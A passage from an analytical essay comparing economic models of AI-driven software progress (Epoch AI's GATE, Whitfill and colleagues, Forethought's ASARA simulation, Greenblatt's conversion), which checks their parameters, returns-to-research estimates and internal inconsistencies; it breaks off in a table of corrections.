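Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of the world economy in which money is the research input. A simulated planner divides each year's world output, initially $110 trillion, between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks, output rises, and the planner has more to invest. AI speeds up software research only through this extra money, since the equation for software contains no AI researchers. In the symbols of the earlier law of motion, it reads

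growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−β) × (log S_max − log S) / log S_max

I is the number of dollars spent on software research each year, and θ is a scaling constant. The last factor represents a ceiling on software efficiency. It equals 1 at the start of the simulation, when S is 1, and shrinks to zero as S approaches S_max.

| Quantity | Default | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| S at the start of 2025 | 1 | definition |
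| Starting growth rate of S | 70% a year | existing estimates of software progress |
| Starting value of I | $5 billion a year | 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.4 × 0.35 |
| β | 0.32 | 0.4 / 1.25 |
| θ | 0.0307 | the value that makes S grow at 70% at the start |
| S_max | 10,000 | rough guess, with a range from 50 to 100 million |

The starting growth rate corresponds to a doubling every 12 months, which is within the range of 9 to 16 months that Epoch AI quotes from studies of vision and language models.

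The values of λ and β show how changing the input changes r. Epoch AI began with researchers. Erdil and colleagues had estimated λ at about 0.4 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records, and had found an r of around 1.25 across several kinds of software. Dividing 0.4 by 1.25 gives a β of 0.32. Epoch AI then assumed that 1% more money brings only 0.35% more research labour, which lowers λ to 0.14 but leaves β alone. The r for money is therefore

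r = 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 0.44

The same evidence on software gives an r of 1.25 per doubling of researchers and 0.44 per doubling of dollars. Doubling the budget buys 27% more labour, which speeds up software progress by only 10%.

With an r this low, spending would have to grow about fivefold a year to sustain the starting growth rate of 70%, even without the ceiling. If spending instead stays at $5 billion a year, growth falls to about 25% a year by the time software is ten times as efficient. Restoring the original rate at that point would take about 1,500 times as much money, or $7.5 trillion a year, compared with about 190 times as much without the ceiling.

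Epoch AI argues that using money avoids the need to track human and AI labour separately, and that money becomes a better measure of input as research depends less on people. This is reasonable, but it fits poorly with a fixed λ. The 0.35 applies when a bigger budget has to attract scarce researchers. If money could buy AI researchers at a constant price, 1% more money would bring 1% more labour, and r would return to 1.25. A user can raise λ by hand, but the model doesn't raise it as automation proceeds.

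The ceiling is a guess based on several rough arguments. One is based on the gap between a leading image classifier and a theoretical minimum for the task, which suggests that ten orders of magnitude of savings might be possible. Another is based on the gap of twelve orders of magnitude between the 10^24 operations that a human brain may perform in 30 years and Davidson's figure of 10^36 for training AGI. The default is closer to the result of a more modest argument, that software improved by about four orders of magnitude in the decade after 2014 and another four seem more likely than not.

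The paper contradicts itself in places, so anyone who copies its defaults should check them against the calculations. The ceiling is 10,000 in a table but 100,000 in the text. Starting spending is $5 billion in the table but $10 billion in a heading, though this matters little because θ adjusts to keep the starting growth rate at 70%. The table also appears to swap the default for λ with its lower bound of 0.0625. Using 0.0625 as the default would cut r to 0.2.

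In GATE, S multiplies all the compute available for AI, and the planner divides the total between training and running AI systems. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many "digital workers" on a given task, and can add effective compute to the largest training run twice as fast. Operations already spent on that run still count at their old value. GATE therefore applies the whole training gain to runtime compute, which is a generous assumption. *GATE* acknowledges that algorithms may reduce the cost of existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier, and that effective compute doesn't distinguish these two effects. Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that the outputs depend on such assumptions and aren't its own forecasts.

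### Algorithmic progress driven by experiment compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and leave researchers out of their model. They forecast how the time horizon of AI systems would change if compute growth slowed. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute grew exponentially.

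The model has two equations. With Y for the time horizon, C for training compute and E for experiment compute, they are

Y = F(S × C)

dS/dt ∝ E^λ S^(1−β)

Here S multiplies training compute only. Runtime compute doesn't appear, so better software never supplies more researchers. The second equation is the usual law of motion with experiment compute as the research input, and on a steady path it gives

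growth of S = r × growth of E

Software growth tracks compute growth because nothing else in the equation drives it. If compute growth halves, software growth gradually halves too, as ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues expect this adjustment to take months, but the time depends on λ. If compute grows at 130% a year, software growth gets halfway to its new rate in about 6 months at λ = 1 and in 16 months at λ = 0.4.

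If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the growth of the horizon is

growth of Y = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective training compute. From two families of open models, Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. Suppose that r is 0.95 and compute grows at 130% a year. The horizon then grows at 115% a year and doubles every seven months. If compute growth falls to 65%, the doubling time rises to more than 14 months.

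Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth without using a value of r. They divide past horizon growth by past compute growth and multiply the ratio by projected compute growth. They use OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported, and hold growth at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. In these projections, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast puts AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

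The delay is longer at 80% because AI systems reach that milestone later, so more of the progress toward it has to happen after growth slows. For example, if growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2030 would slip by two years, and one due in 2035 would slip by seven.

As evidence, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models with an unbalanced mix of size and data. But most of the horizons are inferred from benchmark scores, and METR's tests of the Llama models were less careful than usual.

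This supports the first equation, which links effective compute to the horizon, but doesn't test the second. The Llama and Qwen comparisons hold algorithms fixed, so they can't show whether experiments or researchers produced better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues say their evidence doesn't distinguish their model from others with the same straight-line relationship. They also say their assumption about experiment compute rules out a software-driven acceleration from the start.

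The line also flattens somewhat at the top. Allowing for this in the forecast lengthens the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. More recent evidence casts doubt on the assumption of steady horizon growth. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would fit a proportional model only if compute growth had risen to match.

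The same framework yields an estimate of software progress. Dividing horizon growth by γ gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of training compute leaves 127% a year for software, or about 3.5×. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this figure, although it includes post-training, is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining. The 95% interval around the 3.5× figure runs from about 2× to 37×, so the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

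When they include the contribution of human researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67, but the cited source estimated that weight for compute. Correcting the error would bring the result closer to 50%, so it doesn't weaken their argument. However, the check assumes human staff growing 1.6× a year and doesn't cover AI labour, which could grow much faster.

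### Inputs that grew together

The efficiency record can't separate the effect of researchers from the effect of compute, because leading laboratories expanded both at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report that OpenAI's staff has grown at about 85% a year and its compute spending at about 130% since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They put the growth of training efficiency at 110%. The table compares that rate with three measures of input.

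| What drives software progress | Growth of input | r | r when only labour grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 85% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Two thirds compute, one third staff | 115% | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Compute alone | 130% | 0.85 | 0 |

Each row fits the past equally well, and the values of r in the third column are fairly close. The last column shows what happens if AI multiplies research labour while compute stays flat. Progress can accelerate if staff produced all the gains, since r is still 1.3, but no amount of extra labour helps if compute produced them all.

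Ho and Whitfill use the middle row. They assume that research input is a product of compute and labour, each raised to a power equal to its share of research spending. In a competitive market, a company divides its spending so that an extra dollar on either input brings the same benefit, so the spending shares can be used to measure how much each input contributes. They guess that compute's share is between 59% and 75%, with a central value of 67%. With compute fixed, r falls by a factor of three. Forethought makes a similar correction in its own estimates.

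The spending rule is weaker for AI laboratories than for ordinary firms because laboratories may not be able to hire as many good researchers as they want at the going wage. In that case, researchers contribute more than their share of the budget suggests. Measuring the input in money doesn't avoid the problem. A total research budget pays for both people and chips, so it can't separate their effects, and GATE's starting $5 billion covers only salaries.

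Estimates of r also depend on which research is counted as input. When Ho and Whitfill measure input by the number of published papers, their central estimates of r exceed 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with the highest for language models. But counting only papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections used in the Transformer, which owe a lot to work on vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so a wider count would raise r.

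A longer record of the same kind wouldn't help much, because separating the rows would require periods in which labour grew much faster than compute, or the reverse. Even then, a modeller would be extrapolating to far larger changes. Ho and Whitfill note that the standard law of motion puts no firm limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so a sudden, large increase in AI labour produces almost immediate progress. In practice, some experiments would have to finish before others could begin.

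### How far research labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for the missing evidence in how laboratories responded to changing prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the resulting change in how much of each laboratories use could show how easily one replaces the other.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs, with K for research compute and L for labour, as

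research input = [w K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where w is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 this becomes the product that Ho and Whitfill use. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour with compute fixed and equal weights, along with the condition for software growth to become explosive once AI can replace human researchers.

| σ | Research input after 1,000× labour | Condition for explosive growth |
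|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | ideas get easier to find (β below 0) |
| 1 | 32× | r × labour's weight above 1 |
| 2 | 266× | r above 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, compute eventually becomes a hard limit, however much labour AI supplies. Software could then grow explosively only if each discovery made the next one easier, in which case human researchers could set off the explosion on their own. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. In their model, S multiplies runtime compute because it sets the number of AI researchers.

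They assembled 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Relating compute per employee to the price of labour relative to compute gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the training compute of the laboratory's current models. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

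The two versions give different results because they measure different prices. One uses the price of an operation, which fell sharply while wages did not. Laboratories bought far more operations per employee, as they would if compute can replace labour. The other uses the price of an experiment near the frontier, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew so quickly. Laboratories did not replace these experiments with additional staff as much as they would have if substitution were easy.

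Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. The first has better data, but if raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely.

The data on research compute are too thin to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Once the regression controls for training compute, research compute is fixed too, and headcount is the only input that can vary. The −0.10 therefore shows that headcount hardly responded to relative prices among laboratories with similar training compute, but it provides no independent information about how many experiments any laboratory ran. Whitfill and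 Wu acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

The first version is also less stable than the paper suggests. Its σ is 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below the threshold. Using local wages to correct for reverse causation changes little: the estimates for the two versions become 2.77 and 0.13.

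### Replies to the compute bottleneck

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields imply. Researchers with more time can choose experiments more carefully, or design smaller ones that answer the same question. A related argument is that the ratio of compute to labour has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input halting progress. This is evidence against a low σ if the input is raw compute, but much weaker evidence if the input is near-frontier experiments, because their number may have changed far less.

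Another reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs as well as increasing the number of researchers. If S doubles and a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, both inputs grow and neither holds back the other, so a low σ doesn't rule out explosive growth. Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this by assuming that better algorithms enlarge the frontier model and the experiments by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. They cancel only if the laboratory keeps training larger effective models. It could instead hold capability steady for a while and use each efficiency gain to run more experiments at that level.

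This reply is weaker for techniques that only make models cheaper to run, because they would add researchers without adding training experiments.

The estimates also treat all labour as the same. Laboratories could hire more people, but not people who think a hundred times faster or have much better judgement about which experiments to run. AI might supply such labour, and past hiring decisions provide no evidence about how well that labour would replace compute. I therefore put little weight on either value of σ as a forecast.

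### Evidence that could separate the inputs

Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further statistics on historical data. A laboratory could assign compute budgets to researchers at random and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. Scaling tests could show whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers need fewer near-frontier experiments and compute is less of a bottleneck. However, testing a method at frontier scale takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

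In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask AI companies for figures that outsiders can't obtain, including how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories, how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The spending figures would replace Ho and Whitfill's guess of 67% and the fixed ratio of one third in Whitfill and Wu's data.

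Cunningham and colleagues also try what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, which relies less on crediting past gains to one input. They estimate how much each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises the productivity of AI research. On their calibration, progress sustains its own acceleration if each point adds at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That figure seems to be rising, but it could fall again if experiment compute becomes scarce relative to AI labour.

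## Forethought's model: from an eight-month doubling to a three-month one

Whitfill and Wu could not determine how easily research labour can replace compute. In a simulation published for Forethought in August 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed a middle value, an elasticity of substitution of 1, and modelled how software improves with a fixed stock of chips.

The simulation starts when a developer deploys ASARA, which Forethought defines as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but a weaker definition would start the simulation while growing compute, which the model leaves out, still drives much of the acceleration, and a stronger one would start it after much of the acceleration had already happened.

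From that day on, compute stays constant, and nobody pauses to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. Each doubling of effective compute improves capabilities as much as it has in recent years. Holding compute constant is a conservative choice, as the paper acknowledges. Forethought also offers a calculator in which compute keeps growing at a constant rate after automation.

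The equations are the usual law of motion with labour L and experiment compute C as inputs:

growth rate of S = a R^λ S^(−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L ∝ S

The last line closes the loop, because AI now supplies all the labour. Since C never changes, it disappears into the constant. The central values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give

growth rate of S ∝ S^(αλ − β) = S^(0.30 − 0.25) = S^0.05

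When software doubles, the extra labour raises the pace of progress by 23% (2^0.3), but further improvements become harder to find, which lowers it by 16% (2^−0.25). The pace therefore rises by a net 3.5% per doubling. In the paper's notation, αλ is p, so p = 0.3 and the returns to research are r = p/β = 1.2. Davidson and Houlden reached this value of r by adjusting an estimate for computer vision.

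### Two cuts to the doubling time

These exponents determine how the pace changes, but the model also needs a starting pace. Forethought begins with Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shortens that doubling time to six months, and then shortens it to three.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth per year | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, pretraining only | 8–9 months | 2.5–2.8× | |
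| Training efficiency, with post-training | 6 months | 4× | judgement |
| S, counted in parallel copies | 3 months | 16× | one doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of S |

The cut to six months rests on an empirical claim that AI software improves faster than the pretraining record shows, but the paper gives no calculation for it. A six-month doubling is 4× a year, which now looks cautious because later estimates that include post-training are higher, at 6× a year in the 2025 benchmark study by Ho, Denain and colleagues and about 10× in Ho's best guess.

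The doubling time drops from six months to three because S in this model is roughly the square of training efficiency, not because software improves faster. When training efficiency doubles every six months, its square doubles every three. If a modeller copied the three-month figure into a model where S means training efficiency, software would improve 16× a year instead of 4×.

The change of unit still matters for the feedback loop, in which labour rises in proportion to S. The loop is much stronger if doubling training efficiency is equivalent to having four times as many researchers rather than twice as many.

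### What a better model is worth in copies

Forethought counts an improvement as one doubling of S if it speeds up AI progress as much as running twice as many copies in parallel would. At p = 0.3, twice as many copies make research only 23% faster, so a modest improvement in a model can count as a doubling. The claim that one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of S therefore means that doubling training efficiency makes the AI research staff about 1.5 times (2^0.6) as productive.

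Davidson and Houlden get the factor of two by adding two effects. First, a developer whose training efficiency has doubled can train a model with twice the effective compute, and this better model produces more per unit of runtime compute. They call this gain N, measured in doublings. Second, the new algorithms reduce the runtime compute the better model needs by a factor of √2 compared with the old algorithms, which adds half a doubling, for a total of N + ½ doublings.

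Toy machine-learning experiments put the total at about 1.7, and studies of human productivity put it at about 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and settles on 2.

The half applies to software that saves parameters and data equally. Replacing it with φ, the share of a training gain that reaches running costs, gives a range for the doubling time of S, starting from six months for training efficiency:

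| Source of the training gain | Using the toy experiments (N = 1.2) | Using the human studies (N = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Better data only (φ = 0) | 5 months | 3 months |
| Fewer parameters and less data (φ = ½) | 3.5 months | 2.4 months |
| Fewer parameters only (φ = 1) | 2.7 months | 2 months |

Three months is a reasonable central value, but N is uncertain too. Toy experiments are far removed from AI research. Studies of people can show how much more a more capable worker produces, but applying them to AI also requires estimating how much ability a given amount of compute provides. Published guesses at that amount differ severalfold.

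It is also unclear whether a better researcher is more like an extra researcher or a faster one. In Forethought's arithmetic, 30 times as many researchers speed up software progress 2.8-fold (30^0.3), while researchers who think 30 times as fast speed it up 5.5-fold (30^0.5). Doubling researchers' speed therefore has the same effect as about 1.7 (1/0.6) doublings of their number. If a more capable model resembles a faster one, a factor based on output per worker is too low.

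The simulation has a related problem. Its runs draw p at random from 0.15 to 0.6 but keep the starting doubling time at three months. If a doubling of training efficiency does make research 1.5 times as fast, it is worth two doublings of copies at p = 0.3, but only one at p = 0.6 and four at p = 0.15. In that case, the factor of two should fall as p rises.

This evidence supports counting a doubling of training efficiency as more than its saving in running costs, because more capable researchers are also valuable. But the exact value of 2 is a judgement, and 1.5 or 3 would be about as easy to defend.

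### The first doublings after full automation

The doubling time on the first day is three months divided by the initial speed-up from ASARA. Forethought estimates this speed-up in several ways. Five AI researchers estimated that ASARA would accelerate AI progress as a whole by 2× to 20×, with a geometric mean of 5×. Davidson and Houlden double this to 10× for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of acceleration separately, the result was 28× for software. The model's equation gives 2.8 × 5.5, or about 15×.

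Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value of 8×, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have found the easy improvements before ASARA arrives. The first doubling then takes

3 months / 8 ≈ 11.4 days

At the ends of their range, 2× and 32×, it takes about 46 days or 3 days.

Each later doubling follows from the one before it:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

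With p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, the exponent is 0.3 × (0.833 − 1) = −0.05, and the multiplier is 0.966. The second doubling therefore takes 11.0 days.

The model then lowers r slightly because it assumes returns decline steadily as software approaches a ceiling. After one doubling, r has fallen to between 1.17 and 1.19, depending on the distance to the ceiling. The third doubling takes 10.7 days, bringing the total improvement to eightfold, measured in copies, in about 33 days.

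### Converting doublings into years of AI progress

Forethought reports its results in years of AI progress at the rates of 2020 to 2024, and assumes that compute and software each supplied half of that progress. With compute frozen, one year of AI progress therefore requires two years' worth of software progress, or eight doublings of S. Likewise, an eightfold acceleration of software progress produces a fourfold acceleration of AI progress. With the central values, the first eight doublings take about 82 days.

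The half-and-half split fits the six-month doubling time. If training efficiency grows 4× a year and training compute also grows about 4×, effective compute grows about 16× a year, or four doublings, two from each source. But elsewhere the paper says that effective compute has grown roughly 10× a year. Combining the growth in compute with the original eight- or nine-month doubling, which excludes post-training, gives about that figure. If effective compute grew 10× a year and efficiency doubled every six months, software's share would be 60%.

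An error in the assumed software share of AI progress would partly cancel out. The researchers' survey answers referred to AI progress as a whole, so Davidson and Houlden doubled them to get a figure for software, then halved the simulation's software progress to convert it back to AI progress. With a software share of 40%, they would have multiplied the survey's 5× by 2.5 and later by 0.4, which gives 5× again. The 15× from the equation refers to software from the start, so an error in the share would affect the result.

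How the simulation compares with recent experience also depends on the reference period. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so a year's progress at the older rate would now take closer to six months.

The unit also depends on how AI is built today. In an online discussion of the Forethought paper, Davidson considered a new paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Algorithmic efficiency might rise by only a couple of orders of magnitude when measured within that paradigm, but effective compute would have risen enormously by the standards of the old one, which would count as many years of progress.

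### The ceiling and its unit

Forethought first measures the distance to the ceiling in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training efficiency. It puts 30 years of human learning at 10^24 operations. If training ASARA takes 10^28, human learning is four OOMs more efficient. To allow for uncertainty, the paper uses a range of two to six.

It then estimates how much better than human learning software could become:

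| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data relative to the brain's size | 10–100,000× |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3–10× |
| Better-quality data | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| The best of the variation between people | 3–10× |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30× |
| Direct communication between copies | 3–10× |

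Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper bound to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the items may overlap. Adding the gap between ASARA and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

Most of the entries are guesses. The largest comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain, which has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 "data points" in 30 years, at one a second. The brain may follow a quite different rule. The Forethought paper calls the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty" and notes that the largest gain Epoch AI reports for language models was two OOMs in three years. A commenter complained that the paper, even with 40 pages and random sampling, does too little to stress how crude the estimates are.

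These OOMs refer to frontier capability gains, meaning gains in capability at fixed training compute. Davidson and Houlden expect much less room to cut the compute needed for a fixed capability. But the eight- or nine-month doubling time measures how fast that compute requirement falls, so the model combines a rate of progress measured at fixed capability with a limit defined by frontier capability.

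The simulation takes the ceiling as a number of doublings of S, which Forethought calculates in two steps. It first converts 6–16 OOMs into 6–16 years of AI progress, at 10× a year. In a footnote, it then converts those years into doublings by assuming that effective compute has doubled four times a year. Taken literally, this puts the ceiling 24 to 64 doublings away.

But those are doublings of effective training compute. Each equals two doublings of S under the paper's own conversion, so the ceiling should be 48 to 128 doublings of S away.

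The simulation can't be using the literal version, because the published results give an 18% chance of at least ten years of AI progress within one year. Ten years of progress from software alone would take 80 doublings of S, which is impossible if the ceiling is at most 64 doublings away. Eight doublings of S per year of AI progress, instead of four, would fit both the results and the definition of S. The footnote is therefore a poor guide for rebuilding the model.

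A smaller mismatch remains because the model converts OOMs to years using growth of 10× a year, but converts years to doublings using 16×. The central estimate of 11 OOMs becomes 11 years, then 44 doublings of effective compute, which is 13.2 OOMs. This puts the ceiling about a fifth further away than the original estimate.

With the ceiling 88 doublings of S away, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after about 15 doublings, or roughly two OOMs of training efficiency. The first doubling takes 11.4 days and the fastest takes 8.6. With the central values, the feedback loop speeds up progress by about a third, while the arrival of ASARA speeds it up eightfold.

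### Greenblatt's split into copies, speed and ability

A software level counted in copies doesn't describe the AI systems that a developer would actually have, because most of the gain could be in quality. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a more concrete conversion in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. For AI already at the level of top human experts, he guesses that each OOM of effective compute from better software could bring three changes at once:

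- 3 times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- a 20-fold better rank among human professionals, such as from 1,000th best to 50th best

His example is an improvement of six OOMs, his median guess for the first year after full automation. He starts from 20,000 AI researchers, each thinking at 50 times human speed and about as good as the tenth-best person in the field. After six OOMs, the developer has 20 million AI researchers, each thinking at 200 times human speed. Their rank has improved by about eight OOMs, which takes them far past the best human. For such cases, he suggests imagining the best researcher from many copies of Earth.

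Greenblatt thinks that rank understates progress beyond the human range. The best Go program that developers could train today with 10^25 operations would, he expects, easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. He therefore prefers to measure ability in standard deviations (SDs) within a profession, and puts the gain at about 1.2 SDs per OOM. The evidence in the Redwood Research article varies widely:

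| Comparison | Gain per OOM of compute |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams for people | about 1 SD |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | about 1 SD |
| AlphaGo Zero during training | 2–4 SDs |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2–6 SDs |

Results vary a good deal even within the first row. With perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and by 1.9 SDs in calculus.

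Forethought borrows this conversion to illustrate six years of progress, which would take a developer from 30,000 expert-level AIs at 30 times human speed to 30 million far more capable ones at 120 times. The borrowed numbers don't quite match the assumptions behind the three-month doubling. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer that uses a tenfold training gain to build a better model can also run about three times as many copies only if φ is close to 1. The factor of two is based on a φ of ½. At that value, the better model takes as much compute to run as the old one, so the number of copies stays the same.

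If each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of S, an OOM of training efficiency multiplies S by 100. Greenblatt's gains in copies and speed multiply labour by only 3.75. If both conversions hold, the remaining factor of about 27 has to come from the 1.2 SDs of ability, so an AI 1.2 SDs more able must be worth about 27 of its predecessors working in parallel.

That is less extreme than it sounds, because adding parallel copies speeds up progress so little in this model. At p = 0.3, 27 times as many copies make software progress only 2.7 times as fast. Redwood Research observes that the best research scientist at an AI company gets far more out of a given amount of compute than the median one does, so a gain of this size is plausible within the human range. Greenblatt warns that returns to ability could fall sharply beyond that range, and that data on human researchers would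 not show it.

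## Returns to software research in the Forethought papers

In Forethought's simulation, software progress jumps when AI takes over the research. Whether it then keeps speeding up depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Davidson and Houlden set r at 1.2. They build on a March 2025 Forethought paper in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the research workforce. Both papers start from Epoch AI's 2024 study of idea production.

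### Why the threshold is 1

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and better software only lets the same chips run more copies of the researcher. If the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers and each later doubling takes three times as many as the one before, the first doubling takes two months. Two researchers then need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

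If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months, and so on. The total stays under eight months however many doublings there are, so software in the toy model becomes infinitely good by then. In reality, physical limits would stop it first.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and a workforce twice as large does the work. This gives

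next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

The slowing case has an r of 0.63, and the accelerating case has an r of 1.7. At r = 1, the two effects cancel. Davidson and Houlden's formula also includes a penalty for parallel work, which weakens the acceleration or slowdown but doesn't change the threshold of r = 1.

An r below 1 can still mean fast progress for a while. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. With r at 3, those four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

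Nobody can observe this loop yet, so Eth and Davidson estimate r from growth rates from when humans did the research. Their roughest example covers algorithms of all kinds, whose median efficiency on large problems improved by 28% a year. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, and dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4 (3.6 with continuous rates). But few programmers invent algorithms, and Eth and Davidson advise treating this figure especially cautiously.

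### Epoch AI's estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues fitted the law of motion to data on American productivity, the chess program Stockfish, and several other software fields with few observations. They converted Stockfish's chess ratings into efficiency using a published relationship between the program's speed and its rating, so a gain of 99 rating points counts as one doubling of efficiency.

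Erdil and colleagues treat progress as partly random, because dividing one growth rate by another ignores how uneven progress is. Stockfish, for example, improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. In their model, research input determines the expected progress over a period, and actual progress varies around that, with occasional jumps. For productivity and chess, they looked for the parameters that make the observed record most likely. For the fields with few observations, they started with broad ranges for the parameters and narrowed them with the data, which gives a range of plausible values for r.

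Erdil and colleagues report that their estimates of r depend substantially on how the model represents chance. One version assumes that all research done at the same moment shares the same luck, while another gives each unit of research its own.

When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the American productivity data, six runs gave a negative λ, meaning that more researchers would slow progress. The estimate of r has no meaningful margin of error unless those runs are excluded, in which case it is 0.25 ± 0.06.

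Eth and Davidson report these central values for software:

| Field | What improved | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Training compute for a given accuracy | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Training data for a given performance | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (testing whether a logical formula can be true) | Efficiency of solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | Efficiency of solvers | 1.1 |
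| Computer chess | Efficiency of the program | 0.8 |

A footnote in the August paper lists the same four values for the fields other than vision but mixes up the labels. It assigns 1.6 to Boolean satisfiability and 3.5 to "problem solvers", and leaves out reinforcement learning.

Both Forethought papers rely mainly on the estimate of r for computer vision, which is closer to frontier AI than the other fields. The 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate doesn't establish that r is above 1. The range also depends on the assumption that the number of researchers is the right measure of input. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that suggests r is at least as high as for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.3, based on OpenAI's staff numbers, is close to the computer vision estimate.

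The researcher count matters as much here as in Davidson's 2023 model. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in vision doubled about every nine months, a continuous growth rate of 92% a year. If growth was steady, an r of 1.4 implies that research input grew at a continuous rate of about 66% a year. Davidson had used 20% for the same field. With that figure, he got an r of about 2.5 even from the slower ImageNet series. With input growth of 66%, that series would have given an r of 0.8.

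### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden apply five corrections to the vision estimate. Some raise it a lot and others cut it a lot, but these changes nearly cancel, so the final estimate is close to the original.

| Correction | Change | r | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value for vision | | 1.4 | Data, with a wide range |
| Better models are worth more than extra copies | × 2 | 2.8 | Judgement, informed by two kinds of study |
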